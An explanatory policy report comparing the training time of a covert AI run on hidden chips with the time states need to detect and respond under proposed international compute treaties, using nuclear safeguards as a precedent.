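# Covert AI Training Time Compared with the Speed of Detection and Response

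## Limits on AI training and the problem of hidden chips

Covert AI training means secretly training an AI model on computer chips hidden from monitoring under an international agreement. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. Under each draft, states would promise not to train AI models above a certain size and would let others check how they use their chips. A state could cheat by hiding some chips and training a forbidden model on them. Whether the agreement then works depends on how long the training takes and how long other states need to discover it and respond.

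Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, and fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to make it safe. They say halting AI development would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so a government could want a halt even if it didn't share their fear of extinction.

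### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training sets the values of the weights, which start out random. A program runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. A training run is this whole process from start to finish. Developers usually begin with pre-training on general material, followed by post-training, which prepares the model for particular work such as answering questions or writing software. Both count as training in the treaty text by Scher and colleagues.

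AI training comes down to additions and multiplications, and the usual measure of a training run's size is the number of these operations. Each is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a million billion billion of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, which measures how fast one or more chips can work. The difference is like that between distance and speed. People in the field use "compute" loosely for both.

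Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or just under 10^15.

Even at that speed, a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations. Developers shorten this by splitting the run across a cluster, a large group of chips wired to work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes "large-scale" use of compute to mean thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Ordinary processors are a poor substitute because AI chips do vast numbers of multiplications at once, have very fast memory nearby, and are connected by high-speed links in a data centre. The chips need these links because they must keep exchanging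 their corrections to the weights during a run.

Those exchanges take time, and a chip often sits idle while it waits for numbers from memory or other chips, so no real run reaches the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The share of peak speed that a run reaches is its utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate what well-known models cost to train. The assumed utilisation can change an estimate considerably. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 730 days on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. That figure holds only if the chips work at peak speed without a break. At 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and the same run takes about 1,800 days, or nearly five years.

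### Why the drafts limit compute and track chips

People who fear dangerous capabilities would prefer to limit them directly. But, as MIRI's staff explain, nobody can know what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it begins, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute the most suitable metric at present for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly describes it as a proxy for capability that can trigger regulation. The EU's AI Act and a former American executive order both used training compute thresholds.

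Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's capability. Better data and better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same number of FLOP, so a cap that is safe in one year may be too generous a few years later. Researchers also understand the gains from post-training less well than those from pre-training. The drafters accept these weaknesses mostly because the alternatives are harder to define in advance and harder for a foreign inspector to check.

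Compute also has a physical side, which makes inspection conceivable. A large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips made by very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in their manufacture. Inspectors at a handful of plants could in principle count every new AI chip as it leaves. Nothing comparable is possible for software, which spreads easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce, as Aguirre (2025) observes in *Keep the Future Human*.

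Four of the drafts propose a compute cap, a total amount of computation above which training would be forbidden, and the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Three of these drafts are the proposals by Scher, Al Ramiah and Aguirre. The fourth is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The figures below follow the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

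| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 FLOP as an example of an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals that would trigger closer scrutiny, though Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a strict cap. Aguirre's limit counts all the compute that goes into a model's output, including the compute used to run the model as well as to train it.

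Two of the plans also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues would instead require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. They reason that a forbidden training run on anything smaller would be too slow to be worth attempting.

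Proposed caps differ mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Scher and colleagues therefore set a low cap, below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), two models released in 2025 whose weights anyone can download. A run that reached the cap would cost around a million dollars. A lower cap makes violations harder to detect, because smaller operations can break it. MIRI's staff concede that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000.

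### Declared sites and hidden stocks

A state could break a cap at a site that inspectors know about by passing off a forbidden run as permitted work, or by splitting it into pieces that each stay under the limit. Or it could train on a hidden stock, meaning AI chips that it holds outside declaration and monitoring. Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way. States have to check that declared uses of compute are what their owners say they are, and that there are no undeclared uses.

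When a state cheats at a declared site, the other states already know where the site is, and they can have inspectors in the building, cameras on the racks and meters on the power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a regime would be technically sufficient, because if every finer check fails, the operator can still cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the finer checks. They expect that states could get around monitoring devices on and beside the chips until engineers have done substantial further work. But inspectors who have doubts about a known building can go back and look. If a state expels the inspectors and carries on openly, the others lose no time on discovery, and only the speed of their response matters.

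If a state hides a stock of chips, other states must first learn that the chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this is the part of verification most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, and it is the main concern here. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise expect that anyone evading a ban on large training runs would do so covertly. They point out that the chips need not be in one place. Methods for training across distant sites are improving, and several groups of, say, 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a run that none of them could manage alone. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to relying on finding secret data centres.

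Public data give a very rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases on AI hardware, which put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. This estimate is not evidence that anyone is hiding chips. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. In a project limited to large, visible sites, Epoch AI identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the total.

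Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist today, but they expect governments to be more tempted to build them as the stakes become clearer. They argue that old chips will still matter even though newer, better ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A stock large enough for a forbidden training run stays large enough, even as its share of the world's compute shrinks. They also don't think voluntary declarations would settle the matter, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

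New production is easier to control. If inspectors follow every chip from the factory to a monitored building, a hidden stock can contain only chips that its owner held back when the agreement began or smuggled afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, and expect this to remain so for some years. The cheat therefore has a roughly fixed number of chips and needs time to complete a training run with them.

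To stop a covert training run before it ends, the other states must find it and respond in less total time than the training takes.

The end of the training run matters because a finished model is hard to take back. Its weights are a computer file, which whoever holds it can copy freely. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Before the run ends, other states can halt the project by depriving it of its chips, provided that they also seize any partly trained versions. Afterwards, they could seize every chip at the site and still not know how many copies exist elsewhere. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments must control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require much more invasive measures.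 If the model can do AI research, its owner can use it to find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for some of the chips that the agreement denies them.

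## What it means to detect a violation in time

Training time, T, is the calendar time from the start of a forbidden run to its end. Detection time, D, runs from the same start until other states have evidence on which they are willing to act. Response time, R, runs from that moment until their action stops the violation or offsets it. Detection is timely if

D + R < T.

Subtracting R from both sides gives D < T − R. The difference T − R is the detection window, the latest moment at which discovery is still useful. If other states discover the run after that, it will end before their response takes effect.

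Suppose a state has hidden 1,000 H100s and wants to perform 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 29 days. If other states can halt it ten days after they get evidence, they must discover it within 19 days. If they need 60 days, the run will finish 31 days before they can halt it, even if they discover it on its first day. To stop it, they would have to find the project at least 31 days before the run starts, respond faster, or keep the number of hidden chips small enough that the run takes more than 60 days.

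### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have made this comparison since the 1970s. GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion from the audit office of the US Congress, makes it in almost the same form, using terms supplied by Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff director. Conversion time (T) is the time a country needs to turn diverted material into a bomb. If detection takes time D, the warning time is what remains, T − D. Reaction time (R) is how long an effective diplomatic response takes. A warning is timely if the warning time exceeds the reaction time, or T − D > R.

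The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states don't divert material to weapons. Its standard agreement lists two aims, "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection, but doesn't define the key terms. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group worked on the definitions for several years and proposed figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

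The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It defines conversion time as the time needed to turn material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The timeliness goal is the agency's target for how soon it should detect a diversion. The goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and apply to states that the agency has not yet cleared of having undeclared material. The 2022 edition gives the same quantities and conversion times.

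| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
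| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, natural or depleted uranium, thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium); 20 t of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that a cheating state already has the necessary workshops, has practised on dummy parts, and has built and tested everything in the bomb except the nuclear material. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

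Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, finds the shortest conversion time realistic. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. If so, the one-month goal makes little sense, because inspectors could meet it and still discover the loss three weeks after the state had finished its bomb parts. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy, and ten days too short even for the agency's staff to write their report and pass it up to the UN Security Council. For metal, then, D can exceed T before anyone has begun to respond.

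Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, says the IAEA lacks the resources to meet its goals at every facility, and finds little evidence that it has ever prevented a diversion in time. It may never have had the chance, since Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the standard inspections. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. The IAEA wrote in 1983 that the risk of detection should be high enough to make a would-be violator choose some path other than secret diversion. For AI, the equivalent of building a secret facility is keeping a hidden stock of chips.

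### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it dropped its commitments and used its known plants. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, so breakout time is the work required divided by the plant's capacity. According to figures Cochran quotes from the analyst Marvin Miller, a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year can produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, about one significant quantity, in a year. Doubling the capacity halves the time, and starting from low-enriched uranium shortens it further because much of the work is already done.

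Negotiators designed the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers to give a breakout time of about a year, up from the two to three months American officials had estimated. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, to reduce its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. These limits lengthened the breakout time (T), and monitoring shortened the detection time (D). Baker lists continuous monitoring of centrifuge production and storage, with daily inspections at some facilities. If inspectors noticed a breakout within days or weeks, other states would have most of the year left to respond (R).

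That calculation covers only plants that inspectors know about. Miller estimated that a secret centrifuge plant with the same 5,000-unit capacity would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square metres. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's terms "sprinting" for the open route and "hiding" for the secret one, and note that a state may switch from hiding to sprinting if it fears exposure. A state partway through a covert training run could do the same by seizing chips at monitored sites and adding them to the run. Discovery might then shorten T, and responders who had planned around the original end date would be late.

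### From uranium to chips

Most of the nuclear terms have a counterpart in AI training.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI training |
|---|---|
| Separative work | FLOP |
| Significant quantity | The compute cap, or enough chips to reach it in a stated time |
| Diversion | Removing chips from monitoring |
| Conversion time | Training time, T |
| Timeliness goal | A target for D, no longer than T − R |
| Breakout time | Training time on monitored chips that a state openly seizes |

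The reason for monitoring nuclear material also applies to AI. Allison and Herzog explain that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, so monitors concentrate on the uranium and plutonium, whose production needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. In the drafts for AI, chips take the place of these materials.

The comparison first fails on the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Someone with 4 kg can't make up the difference by waiting, but someone with half as many chips can reach the same FLOP total in twice the time. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days and 100 H100s in about 290. Drafters therefore can't set a threshold for hidden chips without also stating how soon they expect to detect them. Chips are also reusable, unlike plutonium in a bomb, so a cluster that has finished training one forbidden model can start on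 another the same day.

A forbidden model is also easier to duplicate than a bomb. A state with one bomb needs another significant quantity of nuclear material to build a second, so late discovery can still keep it from building an arsenal, but a state with one forbidden model can simply copy it. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article in *War on the Rocks*, that a regime that detects the training run only after the model has been copied provides information but no warning.

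The amount of compute needed also keeps falling as algorithms improve, so Baker suggests that an agreement should ideally update its compute cap. Otherwise, as Daley points out, a run could obey the cap and still produce what the cap was meant to prevent, and inspectors would have no violation to detect, however quickly they worked. The physics behind the IAEA's quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium doesn't change in this way, though Cochran and his colleagues think those quantities are about eight times too high.

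Baker also notes that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can pick up on a cloth. AI training has no obvious equivalent, which makes it harder to detect. But Baker adds that far fewer companies make advanced chips than handle uranium, so there are fewer to monitor.

### When the clock starts

The IAEA counts detection time from the diversion of material. T and D, as defined above, are measured from the start of the run. The two starting points can be months apart, since a cheat who has removed chips from a monitored site must still install them somewhere and get the cluster working.

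If this preparation time is P, the cheat needs P + T after the diversion to finish the run, and other states must discover the violation within P + T − R of the diversion. In the example with a 29-day run and a 60-day response, 90 days of preparation would put the deadline 59 days after the diversion. That is still 31 days before the run starts, but other states now have about two months in which they could discover the project by noticing that chips are missing.

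This extra time is available only if someone can notice that the chips are gone. Removing chips from a monitored building leaves a gap in the inventory, but undeclared chips were never in the inventory, and their owner may have finished all the preparations before the agreement came into force. For undeclared chips, it is safer to measure the time available for detection from the start of the training run and not rely on earlier clues. The IAEA is similarly cautious when it assumes that a state has already built every part of its bomb except the nuclear material.

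### Suspicion, evidence and proof

D also depends on what counts as detection. An analyst may suspect a site because of one odd satellite image. Acting on that suspicion requires evidence that persuades the governments that would have to respond, and they may be unable to publish it. Public proof has to persuade governments and citizens who don't trust the accuser, and it can take years longer to obtain.

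Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour shows how much longer detection can take for a government that relies on the IAEA. Israel bombed the building in 2007 on the strength of its own intelligence. Baker recounts that Western agencies told the IAEA about the site only afterwards, and the IAEA then tried to establish what had stood there. Syria said that a large purchase of barite, a mineral, was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave its purpose as acid filtration. In 2011 the IAEA concluded only that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. D had ended by 2007 for Israel, but it lasted nearly four years longer for a government waiting for the IAEA. A delay that long would outlast any training run of the kind considered so far, except one on a few dozen chips or fewer.

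An agreement can allow action without proof of a violation. The IAEA explained in 1983 that, under the standard nuclear agreement, the Director General must inform the agency's governing board whenever inspectors are "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Refusing access to inspectors can be enough, and the board may then impose sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* distinguishes this inability to verify from unambiguous noncompliance, such as a detected diversion, and interprets it as also covering inconclusive investigations. In practice, the rule has shortened D less than its wording suggests. Baker finds that the agency tends to report a state only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

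One reason for this reluctance is that a lower standard of evidence produces more false accusations. When inspectors analyse a plant's accounts, the IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less and, where it wants a high chance of detection, aims for 90%. Nobody has comparable figures for intelligence about a suspected data centre. Governments will want to be surer before bombing such a site than before asking to visit it. An agreement could therefore start with demands for access based on suspicion, and reserve harsher measures for cases with stronger evidence.

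### How often to look and how sure to be

Baker reviewed nuclear non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans to see what they imply for AI. He argues that states must be able to catch violators quickly and reliably. Otherwise, would-be cheats have less to fear and are less likely to be stopped, and honest parties are tempted to cheat first because they expect others to. The strongest widely used verification system of each type has no known major failure. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones states have already managed. This is encouraging about declared chips but is weaker evidence about hidden ones, because the strongest nuclear system has hardly been tested against secret facilities, and its weaker predecessor failed to detect several.

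Baker also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to check. They pick serial numbers at random, and the operator must produce those chips. The number of checks per year is

F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N),

where N is the number of declared chips, M the number a cheat must remove, p the desired chance of catching the removal, and F the number of inspection rounds per year. Baker assumes that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, so one round a year is enough. For a 90% chance with 2.5 billion chips in the world, a deliberately high figure, inspectors would check between 58,000 and 580,000.

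Detecting smaller and faster violations takes many more checks. On H100s at 40% utilisation, even the lower end of Baker's range comes to more than 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. With the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, catching the removal of 10,000 chips in an annual round takes about 4,700 checks, while catching the removal of 1,000 in monthly rounds takes about 560,000 a year. Even monthly rounds may be too slow, because the gap between them must be no longer than the time available for discovery. Sampling also cannot find chips that were never on the list.

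Governments must decide the value of p in the formula. American officials disagreed over a similar question in the 1980s. A 1978 law required them, before approving certain transfers of plutonium, to give foremost consideration to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion. When they approved transfers to Japan and Switzerland, they cited those countries' good non-proliferation records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected that timely warning was essentially a technical matter. GAO decided that officials could also weigh political factors if they still assessed how fast the recipient could build a bomb. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describes a systematic dismantling of the standard from 1978 to 1996.

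Daley argues that how much uncertainty a state will tolerate is always a political judgment. His example is the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley writes that each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on the science. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

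He expects the same argument over AI, about how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Measurements can narrow the dispute. If a method takes 40 days to reveal a run and the window is 19 days, it fails however much risk a government will tolerate. But if it finds seven runs in ten within the window, one government may call that adequate and another useless. Opponents of an agreement can keep raising the standard, and meeting it means more intrusive inspections, which revive the fear of spying that led states to restrict access.

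## How long a training run takes on a fixed number of chips

The figure of 29 days for 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s comes from a short formula. Suppose a run needs C FLOP in total and a state has N chips, each with a peak speed of P FLOP per second and a utilisation of u. The training time is then

T = C / (N × P × u).

At 40% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 useful operations per day. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,000 chips.

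For a language model, developers usually estimate C as 6 × weights × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, each weight is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the program calculates how to correct the weights. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the weights, and only those count in the estimate.

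P depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second because it counts 8-bit operations. Training in 8-bit arithmetic can be faster, but combining the 8-bit peak with a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak gives half the true training time. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses the same formula to find C. It assumes that the United States spends $244 billion a year, about the Apollo programme's peak share of the economy, for three years and then trains for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The result is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic, and would be half that with 16-bit.

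### Frontier models

The table below applies the formula, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. For the named models, it shows how long a state would need to repeat the training on its own H100s, not how long the developers took. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI, except for Beam, a 2026 model from Reflection AI. Beam's total is calculated from its number of weights and training tokens.

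| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | under a day | under a day |
| Beam, 3.3 × 10^24 | 97 days | 10 days | 1 day | under a day |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 years | 61 days | 6 days | under a day |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 years | 110 days | 11 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
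| Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 12 years | 1.2 years | 43 days | 4 days |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents and may miss smaller ones. A state that kept its data centre below that size would need more than nine months for a 10^26 FLOP run and nearly eight years for a 10^27 FLOP run. But it could reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, in about three days.

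Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, or about 100 days on 100,000 chips. Those figures imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak. The table assumes 40% utilisation, so it gives 145 days. Epoch AI warns that its estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

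The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would put the largest runs at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Growth has been uneven, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the last. GPT-5 broke that pattern, which would have required 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s and could complete a run of that size in about 19 days.

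Frontier runs have also become longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 in Epoch AI's sample of 38 models. Epoch AI argues that companies have little reason to train for more than about nine months, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. A simple calculation reproduces this figure, assuming that a developer has a fixed deadline and that a run keeps the chips and methods it began with. Starting earlier then allows a longer run on worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, a run of T years has effective compute proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in these rates, the range is 6 to 14 months.

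A state with a fixed hidden stock of chips can't buy better ones, so it gains only from better algorithms. For such a state, the same calculation gives a limit on run length of 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. This is a rough guide at best. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. It finds that the lengths of past runs are consistent with all but the shortest proposed limits, but don't support the model behind them.

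### Utilisation in practice

Published training runs vary widely in chip utilisation and in how much calendar time they lose to failures, restarts and repeated work.

| Run | Chips | Utilisation | Time spent on lasting progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 12,288 | 55% | no figure |
| Very large test (Meta) | 98,000 H100s | 45% | 44%, or 80% with faster recovery |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,384 H100s | 38% | over 90% |
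| Beam (Reflection AI) | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 77% |
| ByteRobust (ByteDance) | 9,600 | no figure | 97% |

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, collects the ByteDance figures and Meta's record of interruptions. Tom's Hardware reports the utilisation for Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the very large test and reports about 450 trillion FLOP per second on each chip.

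The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives every input needed for a full check of the formula. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each GB300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, which makes the cluster equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation without a break, the run would have taken seven days, but it actually took 21.9 days.

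The formula comes much closer with the measured values. It gives 15.5 days at 18% utilisation, or about 20 days after dividing by 0.77 to allow for lost time. Assuming 40% utilisation caused most of the error. For planning, u should include lost time. This overall utilisation was about 13% for Beam and at least 34% for Llama 3.

Reflection AI was using very new chips, and a mixture-of-experts model does relatively little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves, which tends to lower utilisation. Utilisation dropped further, to 14% and then 8%, when the company trained Beam on longer documents. A secret project with older chips and a simpler model might achieve higher utilisation, but it might also have to manage without the help Reflection AI could get from its suppliers' engineers.

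### Interruptions

In most large runs, all the chips work in sync. When one fails, the whole run stops, reloads the last saved copy of the model, and repeats the work done since that copy was saved. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of them. The run was still productive more than 90% of the time because most of the recovery was automatic.

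Failures waste more training time on larger clusters, since there are more chips to fail and each restart takes longer. On about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues report that training was productive 95–97% of the time. At 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and up to ten minutes to recover from each, which leaves eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Their solution is to divide the cluster into 12 groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, the other 11 groups keep training except for pauses totaling about three minutes, which raises the productive share to 80%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* also concludes that failures won't prevent training on millions of chips if developers save copies of the model in the chips' own memory.

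Salpekar and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in the job on 32,000 chips. A hidden cluster would probably be much smaller. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which fill about 125 servers, would be interrupted once every three and a half days. A Linux Foundation webinar cites a higher rate from other Meta research, one failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 chips.

On Beam, a typical restart took about an hour. The run resumed after ten minutes but needed another 50 to get back to nearly full speed. If each failure takes up an hour, then at the two failure rates a run would lose between 1% and 13% of its time. Restarts would add between a few hours and about four days to a 29-day run on 1,000 chips.

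Inexperienced operators may lose more time. Beam's 103 restarts, and 1.7 days when Reflection AI used the cluster for other work, kept the share of productive time at 73% until engineers fixed a batch of faults. The share was 92% for the last fifth of the run. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 chips of a new and immature type. In March 2025 its longest large job ran for 24 hours before failing, and by July the longest had lasted 80 hours. Repairs depended mainly on outside technicians' schedules, which would be a particular problem at a secret site.

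Averages over all the jobs on a cluster can hide how much hardware failures affect a long run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that hardware failures affected fewer than 1% of jobs but 19% of total chip time. A large training run uses many chips for a long time, so it is far more likely to experience a failure than a short experiment.

### Worn-out chips and spares

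Most interruptions end with a restart, but some chips fail permanently. An ordinary developer replaces them, while a state with a fixed hidden stock must either continue with fewer chips or keep some as spares from the start.

There are no good public figures for how fast AI chips wear out. Tom's Hardware estimates that about 9% of chips fail each year, extrapolating from the 220 chip and memory failures in Meta's Llama 3 run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 30% a year, a figure from the Titan supercomputer, whose older chips lasted 2.8 years on average. The software engineer Sean Goedecke cites evidence that chips last longer. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. The 9% estimate may also overstate permanent losses, since a chip that interrupts a run can often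 return to work after a reset or repair.

If a fraction λ of the remaining chips fails each year and the state has no spares, the run slows as it goes on. Let T₀ be the time the run would take without losses. The actual time is

T = −ln(1 − λT₀) / λ.

| Time without losses | With 9% failing a year | With 30% failing a year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 29 days | 29 days |
| 289 days | 300 days | 330 days |
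| 7.9 years | 14 years | never finishes |

At the higher failure rate, the average chip lasts only 3.3 years and the state has no replacements, so the longest run never finishes. This calculation is slightly optimistic because a failed chip can disable its whole server.

Replacing every failed chip in a 289-day run on 10,000 chips would take about 700 spares at a failure rate of 9% a year and 2,400 at 30%. The operator also needs spares to cover chips that are temporarily out of service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui 2025) projects from two and a half years of error records that large systems need 5–20% more chips than the work requires. Reflection AI left two of the 18 servers in each rack out of Beam's pre-training and used them for less urgent work until the main run needed them. If the stock of chips is fixed, holding back a tenth of them as spares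 lengthens the run by a ninth.

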